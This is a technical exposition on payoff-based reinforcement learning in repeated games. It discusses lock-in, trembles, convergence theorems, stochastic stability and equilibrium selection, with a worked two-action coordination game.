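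The same calculation shows why Arthur's rule can fail in the game where U always pays 2 and D always pays 1. Each of his steps closes about u/(Ck) of the gap, so the probability of the unplayed action shrinks like k^(−u/C), and players can lock in on an action that pays more than C. Since D pays 1, both players can lock in on it if C is below 1. Hopkins and Posch cite an earlier result by Posch that, in a game with two players and two actions each, Arthur's rule does not converge to an unstable rest point if C is greater than every payoff.

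### Why Roth–Erev learners keep trying everything

Under the Roth–Erev rule, in which a player adds each payoff to the propensity of the action played, steps also shrink roughly like 1/k, but the payoff no longer appears in the exponent. Suppose a player starts with propensities of 5 for both A and B and earns 2 from B in every round. After k rounds the propensities are 5 for A and 5 + 2k for B, so the probability of A is 5/(10 + 2k). With a payoff of 20 it would be 5/(10 + 20k). Both probabilities fall like 1/k, so both have an infinite sum over all rounds. A higher payoff increases both the reinforcement and the total by which the player divides, and the two effects cancel.

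The argument also works without an unbroken run. If no payoff exceeds M, a player's propensities after k rounds sum to at most their starting total plus kM. An action's own propensity never falls, so its probability is always at least some constant divided by k. A Roth–Erev player therefore tries every action infinitely often with probability one, whatever the other players do, so lock-in in the strict sense is impossible, even at (A,A).

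A similar dividing line exists in modern reinforcement learning. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) studies a single learner with a fixed reward for each action. The learner uses policy-gradient methods, which adjust its action probabilities in the direction that raises its expected reward. If it can calculate the gradient exactly, a version called natural policy gradient finds the best action much faster than the standard version. But if it must estimate the gradient from the actions it takes, the natural version has a positive probability of settling on any action, including the worst, while the standard version still converges to the best.

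The two versions again differ in how fast the probabilities of unplayed actions shrink. When a learner using the natural version repeats an action, the probabilities of the others shrink geometrically, as they do under reinforcement with constant steps. Under the standard version, each step is proportional to the probability that remains on the other actions, so after k repetitions that probability shrinks roughly as 1/k. Mei and colleagues turned this into a general trade-off between speed and certainty. Without outside information about which action is best, a method that is certain to find it cannot approach the best reward faster than 1/t, where t is the number of rounds. Their proofs assume that the learner observes rewards without noise.

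### Trying an action forever is not enough

A Roth–Erev player may try A infinitely often and still have a strategy that converges to pure B, if the trials become rare enough. Similarly, at a good equilibrium such as (A,A), players keep trying B occasionally while their probability of playing A approaches 1. A proof that players do not also converge to a mismatch has to use the fact that the neglected action gives a higher payoff there.

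Hopkins and Posch proved that, in every finite game, Roth–Erev learners whose propensities all start out positive have zero probability of converging to a rest point that is not a Nash equilibrium. The same holds for any Nash equilibrium that is linearly unstable under the adjusted replicator equation, which divides each player's motion by that player's average payoff. Linearly unstable means that some small displacement from the point grows exponentially. In two-player games, a rest point is linearly unstable under the adjusted equation exactly when it is under the standard replicator equation, so one can use the simpler standard equation.

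In the example game, the theorem rules out both mismatches. It also rules out the mixed equilibrium, because if both players become slightly more likely to play A, their probabilities move further from that equilibrium.

Earlier authors had tried to derive results of this kind from two standard theorems. By one of them, a process with steps of order 1/k converges to the global attractor of its mean dynamics, a point to which every solution leads, if there is one. But in the game where U always gives a higher payoff than D, the profile in which both players choose U is not a global attractor, because a solution that starts where D is played with probability 1 stays there.

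The other theorem, by Pemantle, rules out convergence to an unstable point only if random fluctuations persist there, so it does not cover an unstable pure profile. Lamberton and colleagues call such a point a "noiseless trap".

Hopkins and Posch identify three arguments that fail for these reasons. Rustichini (1999) used the first theorem to argue that a single reinforcement learner finds its best action. Arthur (1993) used Pemantle's theorem for a single learner, and Laslier, Topol and Walliser (2001) used it for games with two players and two actions each.

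Their own proof tracks the probability of the neglected action. Suppose player 1's probability x of playing A were going to zero near (B,A), where A pays about 2 more than B. Player 1 still tries A infinitely often, so A's propensity grows without limit. Once that propensity is large enough, the expected value of 1/x does not rise from one round to the next while the players stay near (B,A). A positive quantity with this property cannot go to infinity, so x cannot go to zero. In the example, the propensity is large enough at about 8, which is the square of the highest payoff (4² = 16) divided by A's advantage of 2. If A's propensity starts at 5, a single payoff of 4 from playing A takes it past this threshold.

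### What Roth–Erev learners do reach

Even when learners cannot settle on a bad endpoint, their strategies might never settle at all. But Hopkins and Posch showed that Roth–Erev learners converge with probability one to a pure Nash equilibrium in two-player games where both players always receive the same payoff, leaving aside games with exact ties. The same holds for games whose payoffs can be rescaled to make them the same for both players. In the example game, the players are therefore certain to end at (A,A) or (B,B), although the theorem does not give the probability of each.

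Beggs (2005) shows in *On the Convergence of Reinforcement Learning* that in two-player constant-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, average payoffs converge to the value of the game, which is what each player can guarantee itself. Strategies also converge if the game has a unique equilibrium that is pure, or a unique equilibrium that is mixed and only two actions per player. In all games, if every player uses the rule, they stop playing actions that iterated dominance eliminates. Iterated dominance deletes any action that does worse than some alternative whatever the others do, then repeats the process on the game that remains.

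Hopkins and Posch could not extend the result for mixed equilibria even to simple cases such as games that become constant-sum only after rescaling. Rescaling leaves the standard replicator equation unchanged except for speed, but it changes the adjusted version.

One would expect players who are already close to a strict equilibrium to learn it fully. Ianni (2011), in *Learning Strict Nash Equilibria through Reinforcement*, calls this a basic requirement for a learning theory and points out that Cross's rule does not satisfy it. With constant steps, a pair near (A,A) can still drift away and freeze elsewhere, however long it has been playing. For Roth–Erev learners, Ianni's theorem gives an upper bound on the chance of straying from the path to the equilibrium, and this bound falls roughly in proportion to the number of rounds already played. The abstract states that the players will reach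 the equilibrium "with probability one", but the theorem gives a probability that approaches one as the players' experience grows.

### Adding a constant to every payoff

Adding the same amount to every payoff changes neither the equilibria nor the standard replicator dynamics. But the lock-in test depends on the size of the payoffs, so the added amount can affect whether players lock in.

With steps of 1/(k + 1), the players in the example game can lock in on a mismatch because it pays 2. If we subtract 1.5 from every payoff, the matches pay 2.5 and 1.5 and the mismatches pay 0.5. The players can still lock in on either equilibrium, but no longer on a mismatch. If we instead change the unit of payment by dividing the original payoffs by 4, none of them exceeds 1, and the players cannot lock in on any profile.

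When the step size is fixed, adding a constant to every payoff changes the probability of lock-in. At ε = 0.1, adding 2 raises the payoff of a mismatch from 2 to 4, and the chance that the players draw (B,A) first and never leave it rises from 0.26 to 4.7 per cent. Subtracting 2 instead gives a mismatch a payoff of 0, so only matches change the strategies, and each match moves both players' strategies in the same direction by the same amount. Two players who start at 50/50 therefore always have identical strategies and cannot end at a mismatch.

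Subtracting the lowest payoff works here because the mismatches happen to be the worst outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. The lowest payoff is already zero, so subtracting it changes nothing. Mutual cooperation still gives each player 3, and players with constant steps can lock in on it even though it is not an equilibrium. Both then earn more than they would at the equilibrium, where both defect.

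No shift that keeps payoffs positive makes Roth–Erev learners freeze, but adding a large constant to every payoff slows them down. If we add 100, a match on A earns 104 and a mismatch earns 102, so the two outcomes reinforce almost equally.

Human learners also respond to added constants, though not in proportion to their size. Erev, Bereby-Meyer and Roth (1999), in *The effect of adding a constant to all payoffs*, discuss an experiment in which people guessed 500 times which of two events would occur, one with a probability of 70 per cent. People chose the likelier event less often when a right guess paid 4 and a wrong one 0 than when the payoffs were 2 and −2, or 0 and −4. The researchers then tried payoffs of 6 and 2, and of −2 and −6. These two groups did not differ significantly, and both learned about as slowly as the group with payoffs of 4 and 0. A model in which people compare each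 payoff with a slowly adjusting reference point had fitted the first experiment, but it wrongly predicted a large difference between the two groups in the second.

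## Experimentation with shrinking steps

Learners whose steps shrink can lock in on a mismatch because nothing makes them try the action they have stopped playing. The simplest remedy is to add trembles, so that a player picks an action at random with probability λ, the tremble rate. A player with two actions then takes each with probability at least λ/2 in every round and cannot repeat one action forever. The update rule stays the same, so the player reinforces whatever action it took, including trembles.

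Other learning rules use the same technique. *A unified stochastic approximation framework for learning in games* (2022) calls it "explicit exploration" in EXP3. Players using EXP3 estimate an action's payoff by dividing the payoff they received by the probability of taking that action, and mixing in some uniform play keeps that probability away from zero.

### The average motion with trembles

Let x be the probability of A in player 1's strategy. Player 1 actually plays A with probability (1 − λ)x + λ/2, and the mean dynamics become

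dx/dt = (1 − λ) · x(1 − x)(u_A − u_B) + (λ/2) · [(1 − x)u_A − x·u_B].

Here u_A and u_B depend on how often player 2 plays A, including trembles. The first term is the replicator motion, slowed slightly. The second term comes from the trembles and is not zero at the corners, where both players use pure strategies. At x = 0 it equals (λ/2)u_A, which is positive because all payoffs are positive. A pure profile is therefore never a rest point once players tremble, but there may be a rest point nearby.

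To find out, we give a small weight p to the action that a player is not supposed to use at a given corner, and keep only the first-order terms in p and λ.

| Corner | Weight p | Average motion dp/dt | Rest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A,A) | either player's weight on B | λ − 2p | p = λ/2 |
| (B,B) | either player's weight on A | λ − p | p = λ |
| (B,A) | player 1's weight on A | 2λ + 2p | none |
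| (B,A) | player 2's weight on B | 1.5λ + p | none |

At the two equilibria, (A,A) and (B,B), trembles raise the weight on the unused action and its lower payoff reduces it, so the two effects balance. Each player also trembles directly to the unused action with probability λ/2. In total, each player plays B in about a fraction λ of rounds near (A,A), and A in about 1.5λ of rounds near (B,B). At (B,A), the unused action pays more, so both effects raise its weight. They could balance only at a negative probability, so the players leave. The same holds at (A,B) with the players exchanged.

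The calculation carries over to any game. If a player has m actions, earns u* at a pure profile and would earn u_s by switching alone to action s, the balancing weight on s is approximately

(λ/m) · u_s/(u* − u_s).

This is positive exactly when u* is greater than u_s. A rest point therefore remains near every strict equilibrium, but not near any pure profile from which some player could gain by deviating.

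Leaving (B,A) can take a long time if trembles are rare. With steps of 1/(k + 1) in round k, the time in the mean dynamics is the sum of the steps, which grows like the logarithm of the number of rounds. At λ = 0.001, player 1 needs about 3.1 units of time to go from pure B at (B,A) to playing A with probability 1/3, when A becomes the better action for player 2 too. The round number grows about 22-fold in that time, so a pair stuck at (B,A) in round 100 would reach that point around round 2,200, and a pair stuck there in round 10,000 around round 220,000. Making trembles a hundred times rarer multiplies these waiting times by ten.

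### Trembling only near a corner

A constant tremble rate also moves the mixed equilibrium. In the example game, at λ = 0.01, the interior rest point has each player choosing A in 32.6 per cent of rounds instead of 33.3. Chasparis and colleagues avoided this by letting a player's tremble rate depend on its own strategy. If m is now the largest probability in the strategy, the player does not tremble at all while m is below some threshold β close to 1. Above the threshold it trembles at the rate

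λ · ((m − β)/(1 − β))².

The tremble rate rises smoothly from 0 at m = β to λ at a pure strategy. With β = 0.995, a player who chooses one action with probability 0.9975 trembles at rate λ/4.

A player needs to know only its own strategy to apply this rule, so learning remains payoff-based. Trembles occur only where a learner might get stuck, so the mixed equilibria in the interior do not move. *Nonconvergence to saddle boundary points under perturbed reinforcement learning* (Chasparis, Shamma and Rantzer, 2015) developed the approach further, also to keep learners from settling on pure profiles that are not equilibria.

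### What the convergence theorem assumes

Removing the bad rest points doesn't guarantee that the players reach a good one, since they might cycle or wander. The 2011 theorem rules out both under several assumptions.

All payoffs must be positive. The step sizes are again 1/(k^ν + 1). Their sum is infinite, so the strategies can still move any distance no matter how many steps have passed. The sum of their squares is finite, so the accumulated effect of chance converges.

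The theorem also requires a Lyapunov function for the mean dynamics without trembles. This is a smooth, nonnegative function V of the strategies that decreases along every solution except at rest points. Such a function rules out cycles, because V would have to return to its starting value when the solution returned to its starting point. Matching pennies, where one player wins by matching and the other by mismatching, has no such function because its replicator solutions circle the mixed equilibrium forever.

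The theorem shows that if the tremble rate is small enough and β is close enough to 1, the players' strategies end up in a small neighbourhood of the surviving rest points with probability one. These are the mixed equilibria in the interior and the slightly displaced pure equilibria.

Every potential game has a Lyapunov function. In a potential game, there is a single function f of everyone's strategies such that when one player alone changes strategy, that player's expected payoff changes by the same amount as f. Setting V to the maximum value of f minus its current value satisfies the requirement. Chasparis and colleagues give two classes of example: games in which all players receive the same payoff, and congestion games in which the cost of a route rises linearly with the number of its users.

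In the example game, f is the common expected payoff. Along the replicator solutions it rises at the rate

x(1 − x)(3y − 1)² + y(1 − y)(3x − 1)²,

where y is player 2's probability of A. Two players at 50/50 expect 2.75, and this expectation is rising by 0.125 per unit of time. Neither term can be negative, and both are zero only at the five rest points.

Other kinds of experimentation can preserve this structure. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* shows that a potential game still has a potential, in modified form, if the players' trembles are replaced by a reward for staying random.

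A further assumption excludes rest points on the boundary of the strategy space other than the corners. The 2011 paper calls this assumption unrestrictive, and it holds in the example game. But it fails if we add a third action C, with a payoff of 3 for matching on C and 2 for every mismatch, because two players who mix A and B in the proportions 1/3 and 2/3 and never play C are then at a rest point on the boundary. Coordination games with three or more actions typically have such points. For Roth–Erev learners, Hopkins and Posch handled such partial mixtures with a theorem of Brandière, which requires randomness only in the directions in which the point is unstable.

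### Excluding the mixed equilibrium

The theorem still allows the players to settle at the mixed equilibrium, where each has an expected payoff of only 8/3. The average motion is zero there, so ruling it out requires analyzing the random steps.

If the players match on A, both strategies move towards A, and if they match on B, both move towards B. If they mismatch, the strategies move in opposite directions. Matches pay more, so they cause larger steps, and the two players' random movements tend to go the same way. That raises f on average, because f is higher when the players agree. For a game with two players, two actions and a common payoff, the expected gain from this effect in one round is

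ε² · x(1 − x) · y(1 − y) · (a − b − c + d) · (a² − b² − c² + d²),

where a and d are the payoffs of the two matches and b and c those of the mismatches. The second-order condition in the 2011 paper requires this kind of gain to be positive near the mixed equilibrium. In the example, the two brackets are 3 and 17, and the gain at the mixture is about 2.5ε². In any game of this form where both matches are strict equilibria, each mismatch pays less than either match, so the condition always holds.

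The published proof has a gap between this condition and the conclusion. It relies on a theorem that a process must leave a region if its guaranteed gains there have an infinite sum. But at the mixture the gain is proportional to ε², and the squares of these steps have a finite sum. Pemantle's theorem completes the proof for the example game. It rules out convergence to the mixture because the players' actions remain random there and, if both players become slightly more likely to play A, the displacement grows at a rate of 2/3 per unit of time. Hopkins and Posch use the more general fact that in two-player games with a common payoff, leaving aside exact ties, every mixed equilibrium is a saddle, which repels the players in some directions and attracts them in others.

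Chasparis describes the second-order condition as practically infeasible to check in games with more than two players, even when a potential function is known. The check first requires finding every mixed equilibrium. The indifference conditions are linear with two players, but with three or more they become systems of polynomial equations because the opponents' probabilities are multiplied together. The next step is to calculate how the players' random steps vary together near each equilibrium, averaging over all action profiles. A game with ten players and three actions each has 59,049 profiles. This difficulty was one reason Chasparis later moved to constant steps and a different method of proof.

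### Where the path from (B,A) leads

Chasparis and colleagues illustrate their result with a solution of the mean dynamics for the example game, starting exactly at (B,A) with β = 0.995 and λ = 0.001. Trembles make the solution leave (B,A), where it would otherwise stay forever. They report that it converges to (B,B), but integrating the equation gives convergence to (A,A).

Player 1 would gain 2 by switching to A, while player 2 would gain only 1 by switching to B, so player 1 moves faster. After about 1.9 units of time, player 1's probability of A has reached 2.5 per cent, and player 2's probability of B only 0.5 per cent. Both players have now left the zone in which they tremble, so the ordinary replicator equations apply.

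Along any solution of those equations, the ratio

x(1 − x)² / [y(1 − y)²]

stays constant. At the mixed equilibrium it equals 1, which lets us work out the border between the starting points that lead to (A,A) and those that lead to (B,B). The border is the curve

x + y + √(xy) = 1.

Pairs above the boundary go to (A,A) and pairs below it go to (B,B). At x = 0.025 and y = 0.995 the left-hand side is about 1.18, so the solution goes to (A,A). Player 1 switches to A and is already playing it more often than not by time 4, while player 2's probability of B peaks at a little over 1 per cent and then falls. A constant tremble rate of 0.001 leads to the same endpoint.

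The theorem is only that the players end near one of the equilibria, so it still holds. The solution also describes only the average motion. An actual pair that leaves (B,A) takes random steps, and a few early matches on B could carry it across the border.

### Settling at the worse equilibrium

Small trembles do not make players prefer the better equilibrium. The rest points near (A,A) and (B,B) are both stable, and each attracts every solution that starts close enough. The area below the border curve is about 0.26, so if we draw both starting strategies uniformly at random, the mean dynamics lead to (B,B) about 26 per cent of the time.

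Chasparis and Shamma (2008), in *Efficient Network Formation by Distributed Reinforcement*, proved that learners with a constant tremble rate and steps of 1/(k + 1) have zero probability of converging to a linearly unstable rest point and a positive probability of converging to any stable one. In their model, players choose which one-way links to form. A player's payoff rises by 1 for every other player from whom information can reach it, directly or through others, and falls with each link it forms.

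Two simulated runs with three players, a link cost of 1/2 and λ = 0.01 ended in different networks. In one, the players formed a ring with three links, which is the efficient network and gives a total payoff of 4.5. In the other, they settled on a network in which one player exchanges links with each of the other two. Everyone is still connected, but the extra link reduces the total payoff to 4. Both runs used the same settings, so the difference is due to chance.

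Once the steps have become small, even simultaneous trembles hardly matter. Suppose two players are near (B,B) in round 1,000, with steps of 1/(k + 1). To reach the region where A is the better action, they would need more than 100 consecutive rounds of (A,A). In round 100,000 they would need more than 10,000. At λ = 0.001, the chance that both play A in a given round near (B,B) is only about two in a million. (With constant steps, the required run does not get longer, so players can go on jumping between equilibria.)

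Other learning rules can do better in potential games. *Finite-time convergence to an $\epsilon$-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (2024) studies log-linear learning, in which a player favours actions with higher payoffs but always keeps some chance of choosing a worse one. If players also choose uniformly at random with a small enough probability, the time they need to get close to an efficient equilibrium grows only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks. But standard log-linear learning requires players to know what each action would earn, and payoff-based players don't have that information.

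Chasparis mentions a payoff-based scheme in which players explore in coordinated phases and reach the efficient equilibrium, but must communicate to do so. Chasparis and Shamma propose a remedy that needs no communication, called dynamic reinforcement. Each player keeps a running average z of its past strategy. Instead of following its current strategy x, it follows x + γ(x − z), adjusted if needed to keep every probability between 0 and 1, and it still trembles at rate λ. The player therefore exaggerates its recent changes in strategy.

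A strict equilibrium is stable under this rule only if γ is less than (u* − u_s + 1)/u_s for every player and every alternative action s. In the example game, the limit is (4 − 2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 at (A,A) and (3 − 2 + 1)/2 = 1 at (B,B). If one player uses a γ between 1 and 1.5, (B,B) becomes unstable while (A,A) stays stable, even if the other player has γ = 0. Chasparis and Shamma (2012) also emphasise in *Distributed Dynamic Reinforcement of Efficient Outcomes in Multiagent Coordination and Network Formation* that a single player can destabilise one equilibrium in favour of another.

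However, the condition is local. It prevents the strategies from converging to the rest point near (B,B), but they might keep circling nearby without ever reaching (A,A). Choosing γ also requires knowing the payoffs at both equilibria, so a designer who has that information could choose it, but the players could not work it out for themselves.

### Trembling enough to leave (B,B)

A larger tremble rate can remove the inferior equilibrium altogether. Let s be the probability with which each player actually plays A, trembles included, and suppose that both players behave alike. Setting the average motion to zero gives

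λ = 2s(1 − s)(1 − 3s)/(3 − 6s − s²).

For a small λ, this equation has three solutions: one near (B,B), one near the mixed equilibrium and one near (A,A). As λ grows, the first two approach each other. They meet at λ ≈ 0.073, where each player plays A in about 20 per cent of rounds, and neither exists above that value.

| λ | Plays A, near (B,B) | Plays A, interior rest point | Plays A, near (A,A) | Average payoff near (B,B) | Average payoff near (A,A) |
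|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.5% | 32.6% | 99.0% | 2.97 | 3.96 |
| 0.05 | 9.3% | 28.3% | 94.9% | 2.84 | 3.80 |
| 0.07 | 16.4% | 23.0% | 92.7% | 2.75 | 3.73 |
| 0.08 | none | none | 91.7% | none | 3.69 |

The calculation assumes that both players behave alike, but its conclusion holds for all starting points. The more often one player plays A, the higher the probability of A at which the other player's strategy comes to rest. Two players with different strategies therefore cannot both be at rest, so the equation gives every rest point. For the same reason, the solutions cannot cycle. Above the threshold, every solution of the mean dynamics converges to the one remaining rest point. Because the trembles have removed the rest points at the corners, that point is a global attractor, and learners with steps of 1/(k + 1) converge to it with probability one.

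This works only if players tremble everywhere. Suppose they tremble only when one action has a probability above β = 0.995, a rule that leaves the mixed equilibrium where it is. Near (B,B), trembles raise the probability of A from zero, but they stop by the time it reaches 0.005, where A's lower payoff pushes it back down. A rest point must therefore lie between 0 and 0.005, however large λ is, so play can stay near the inferior pure equilibrium.

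### What the escape costs

Players who tremble at a constant rate keep making mistakes after reaching the better equilibrium. Just above the threshold, each player plays B in about 7.5 per cent of rounds, and the average payoff is about 3.71 instead of 4. About half of these mistakes are trembles. The rest occur because each tremble reinforces B, which leaves some weight on B in the player's strategy.

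Trembling enough to be sure of reaching (A,A) raises the average payoff from 3 to 3.71 for a pair that would otherwise end at (B,B), but lowers it by about 0.29 for a pair already heading for (A,A). These trembles therefore raise the average payoff overall only if the chance of ending at (B,B) without them is more than about 29 per cent. When starting strategies are drawn uniformly at random, that chance is 26 per cent under the mean dynamics, so players with tiny trembles would average 3.74, slightly more than the 3.71 from larger trembles.

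A designer could avoid most of the permanent loss by starting with λ = 0.08 and reducing it to a small value once the players are near (A,A). The players would then stay there, since that point lies well inside the region that leads to (A,A). But the designer would have to know the threshold, which depends on the payoffs.

The threshold can change even when a change in payoffs leaves the equilibria and the replicator equation the same. If we add 100 to every payoff, the threshold falls from 0.073 to about 0.002. A player who trembles and takes the wrong action then earns over 100 from it and reinforces it almost as strongly as the right one, so rare trembles move the strategy much further.

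Bauer, West and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Bias Learning in Games*, use a form of experimentation without this defect. Their players don't tremble. After each round, the player makes the usual update for Cross's rule and also moves its strategy a little towards a fixed mixture, whatever payoff it received. With a 50/50 mixture, the mean dynamics in the example game are

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(3y − 1) + M(1/2 − x),

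where M is the strength of the pull. Adding a constant to every payoff leaves this equation unchanged. The rest point near (B,B) disappears when M exceeds about 0.21, and the players then earn about 3.79 near (A,A). As with trembles, the remaining rest point is only an approximate equilibrium, since each player could still gain a little by playing A more often.

The size of the tremble needed also depends on how much better one equilibrium is than the other. If a match on B gave almost the same payoff as a match on A, the threshold for λ would be close to 0.25. Players who trembled just enough to remove the equilibrium at B would then mismatch in nearly half of all rounds and get about 3, instead of nearly 4 at either equilibrium.

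## Experimentation with constant steps and moves between equilibria

If the step size ε is constant instead of shrinking, a lucky run of 20 rounds has the same effect in round one million as in round ten. Players who also tremble at a constant rate λ can therefore always leave the profile they are playing.

Suppose ε = 0.1 and the players in the example game have settled at (B,B). They stay there for about 1/λ rounds, until one of them, say player 1, trembles onto A. Player 1 earns 2 instead of 3, but since every payoff is positive, its probability of playing A still rises, from almost zero to 0.2. Usually player 1 then goes back to B, and the probability falls back towards zero. Occasionally it plays A again, which raises the probability to 0.36, and then once more, which raises it to 0.488. If it keeps playing A, it ends up doing so almost all the time, and the players are then at (A,B).

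The pair stays at this mismatch until the next tremble. If player 2 then tries A, it earns 4 and will probably keep playing it, which brings the pair to (A,A). If player 1 tries B, it earns 3, and the pair may return to (B,B). The players therefore move among the four pure profiles forever, with long waits between moves.

### Stochastic stability and the counting of mistakes

Foster and Young introduced the concept of stochastic stability. A state is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time spent in it does not fall to zero as trembles (random deviations) become rare. Young and, separately, Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) then applied the idea to the choice between equilibria.

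*An Algorithm for Computing Stochastically Stable Distributions with Applications to Multiagent Learning* (2012) describes Young's model. Each player remembers its opponent's last m actions, looks at a random sample of s of them, and chooses an action based on that sample. Suppose players choose the best reply to the sample but occasionally make a mistake. In the example game, A is the best reply if more than a third of the sample is A. Leaving (B,B) therefore takes about s/3 mistakes, and leaving (A,A) takes about 2s/3. When mistakes are very rare, players are far more likely to leave (B,B) than (A,A), so they spend nearly all their time at (A,A).

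In *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements*, Chasparis (2025) recounts Kandori, Mailath and Rob's result that a finite population of players settles in the long run on the equilibrium with the largest basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to that equilibrium.

Reinforcement learners need a different calculation because a single tremble is enough for any of their moves. After it, the player's own strategy gives the new action some probability, and the player can complete the move by chance without trembling again. Every move between neighbouring profiles therefore happens at a rate proportional to λ, so making trembles rarer slows all of these moves by the same factor. Their rates differ because the chance outcomes needed after the tremble are more likely for some moves than for others, depending on the payoffs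 and on ε.

### From strategies to a chain of four profiles

*Stochastic Stability Analysis of Perturbed Learning Automata with Constant Step-Size* (Chasparis, 2017) simplified the problem by letting the tremble probability λ go to zero while the step size ε stays fixed. Without trembles, players with constant steps are certain to lock in on some pure profile. If trembles are rare enough, the players have almost always locked in again before the next one, and the chance that two players tremble at once is negligible.

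The long-run behaviour then reduces to a finite Markov chain, a process that jumps between states, here the pure profiles, with fixed probabilities. The probability of a jump from one profile to another is the probability that the players settle on the second after one randomly chosen player trembles once at the first and everyone then follows the learning rule without further trembles.

This reduction holds for every finite game with positive payoffs. It shows that the share of time spent away from the pure profiles goes to zero as λ does, which rules out mixed equilibria as long-run outcomes. The earlier results for shrinking steps needed a potential function and a condition on its second derivatives to rule them out.

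The reduction alone does not rule out the mismatches. The chain can reach every pure profile from every other, so for any fixed ε all four profiles in the example game keep a positive share as λ goes to zero. Chasparis acknowledged that this first result allowed profiles that are not equilibria. Separating the profiles requires a second limit, in which ε goes to zero after λ.

### Resistance and trees

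In a fuller paper on games with positive payoffs, Chasparis estimated the jump probabilities. Suppose a player trembles onto a new action that pays u′. The probability of that action rises from zero to εu′. If the player keeps repeating it, the probability after t rounds is 1 − (1 − εu′)^t, so the chance of an unbroken run that lasts forever is

[1 − (1 − εu′)] · [1 − (1 − εu′)²] · [1 − (1 − εu′)³] · …

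For small ε, the logarithm of this product is approximately −(π²/6)/(εu′). The factor π²/6 is the same for every move, so Chasparis drops it and defines the resistance of a move as

1/(ε × the mover's payoff at the destination).

A move with high resistance is unlikely. The approximation describes only how fast the chance of a move shrinks as ε shrinks. With ε = 0.1 and u′ = 2, for example, the exact product is 0.34 per cent, while the approximation gives 0.03 per cent.

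Chasparis converts the jump probabilities into shares of time using a formula by Freidlin and Wentzell based on trees. Each tree has one profile as its root. Every other profile has one arrow to a profile that differs in one player's action, and following the arrows always leads to the root. A tree's weight is the product of the probabilities along its arrows. A profile's share of time is proportional to the sum of the weights of all possible trees with that profile as the root.

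The formula is exact, but as ε goes to zero the most likely tree outweighs all the others, so it is enough to find the tree with the least total resistance for each root. The profile with the smallest total gets all the long-run weight, or shares it if there is a tie.

The following table lists the resistances in the example game without their common factor 1/ε. The last column is for a variant in which playing A against B gives a payoff of 1 instead of 2.

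| Move by one player | Resistance, original game | Resistance, variant |
|---|---|---|
| (A,A) to a mismatch | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (B,B) to a mismatch | 1/2 | 1 |
| A mismatch to (A,A) | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| A mismatch to (B,B) | 1/3 | 1/3 |

For the root (A,A), both mismatches lead straight to (A,A), and (B,B) leads to one of the mismatches. The total in the original game is 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/2 = 1.

For the root (B,B), the tree with the smallest total runs from (B,A) to (A,A), then to (A,B), and finally to (B,B). Its total is 1/4 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 13/12, slightly less than the 7/6 for sending both mismatches straight to (B,B). For either mismatch as the root, the smallest total is 5/4. The root (A,A) therefore has the smallest total of the four, though by a small margin.

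In the variant, (A,A) and (B,B) are still strict equilibria, and (A,A) still gives higher payoffs. But players can now leave (B,B) only through a payoff of 1. The total for (A,A) rises to 1/4 + 1/4 + 1 = 3/2 and the totals for the mismatches rise to 7/4, while the total for (B,B) stays at 13/12. The players now spend nearly all their time at (B,B), the worse equilibrium.

### What the resistance formula leaves out

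The resistance of a move depends on the payoff at the destination but not on the payoff the player gives up. This is because the calculation counts only unbroken runs, during which the player receives only the new payoff. Moving from a payoff of 2 to 3 therefore has the same resistance as moving from 100 to 3, although the first is an improvement and the second a large loss.

Chasparis's proof assumes that a new action can take over only through an unbroken run of plays, but a player who returns to the old action for a round does not lose all its progress. Suppose ε = 0.01 and player 2 is at (A,B), where it earns 2. It trembles and plays A, earns 4, and now plays A with probability 0.04. If it plays B in the next round, that probability falls by only 2 per cent, to 0.0392. The published bound multiplies the probabilities of the required plays as if the player had only one chance at each,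 but the player has many.

While the new action is rare, each play of it leads to about u′/u further plays on average, where u′ is the new action's payoff and u is the old action's. This ratio is like the average number of new infections caused by each case in an epidemic. It arises because each play adds εu′ to the new action's probability, and this addition fades by a fraction εu per round.

- From a mismatch towards (A,A), the ratio is 4/2 = 2.
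- From a mismatch towards (B,B), it is 3/2.
- From (B,B) towards a mismatch, it is 2/3.
- From (A,A) towards a mismatch, it is 2/4 = 1/2.

If the ratio is above 1, the new action can spread with little luck. For small ε, when the players' actions are mismatched, a tremble towards (A,A) succeeds about 80 per cent of the time, and one towards (B,B) about 58 per cent. At ε = 0.01, the chance of an unbroken run to (A,A) is only about 4 in 10^17. Whether the deviation yields a higher payoff than the old action is therefore decisive for the actual process, even though the formula does not include it.

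If the ratio is below 1, the new action normally dies out, and the chance that it takes over shrinks like e^(−c/ε). The theory of large deviations, which estimates the probabilities of very unlikely events, gives the constant c. For each x between 0 and 1, let θ(x) be the positive solution of

x · e^(θu′(1 − x)) + (1 − x) · e^(−θux) = 1.

Then c is the integral of θ(x) from 0 to 1. If the old payoff is much larger than the new one, c approaches (π²/6)/u′, the value for an unbroken run, because a single return to the old action undoes most of the progress. c is lower when the loss is smaller. In the original game, it is about 0.49 for leaving (A,A) and 0.33 for leaving (B,B).

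The probability of moving out of a mismatch is not exponentially small, so the comparison between the equilibria depends only on which is harder to leave. In the original game (A,A) is harder to leave. In the variant (B,B) is, with c = 1.28 for (B,B) and 0.49 for (A,A). The corrected calculation thus selects the same equilibria as Chasparis's trees. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) compares how hard equilibria are to leave in the same way for a different learning rule.

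### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Game theorists have two older criteria for choosing between equilibria. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it pays every player more than the other equilibria do. Risk dominance, which Harsanyi and Selten proposed, depends on what happens if the other player does something unexpected. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant action is the better one against an opponent who plays each action with equal probability.

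Let a be the payoff from matching on A, d the payoff from matching on B, b the payoff from playing A against B, and c′ the payoff from playing B against A. Suppose that both matches are strict equilibria and a is greater than d. Then (A,A) is payoff-dominant. It is also risk-dominant if a + b is greater than c′ + d. Comparing the tree totals gives a third condition, under which (A,A) is selected if

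1/a + 1/b < 1/c′ + 1/d.

The reciprocals give extra weight to small payoffs. A low b therefore counts more heavily against (A,A) than it does under risk dominance.

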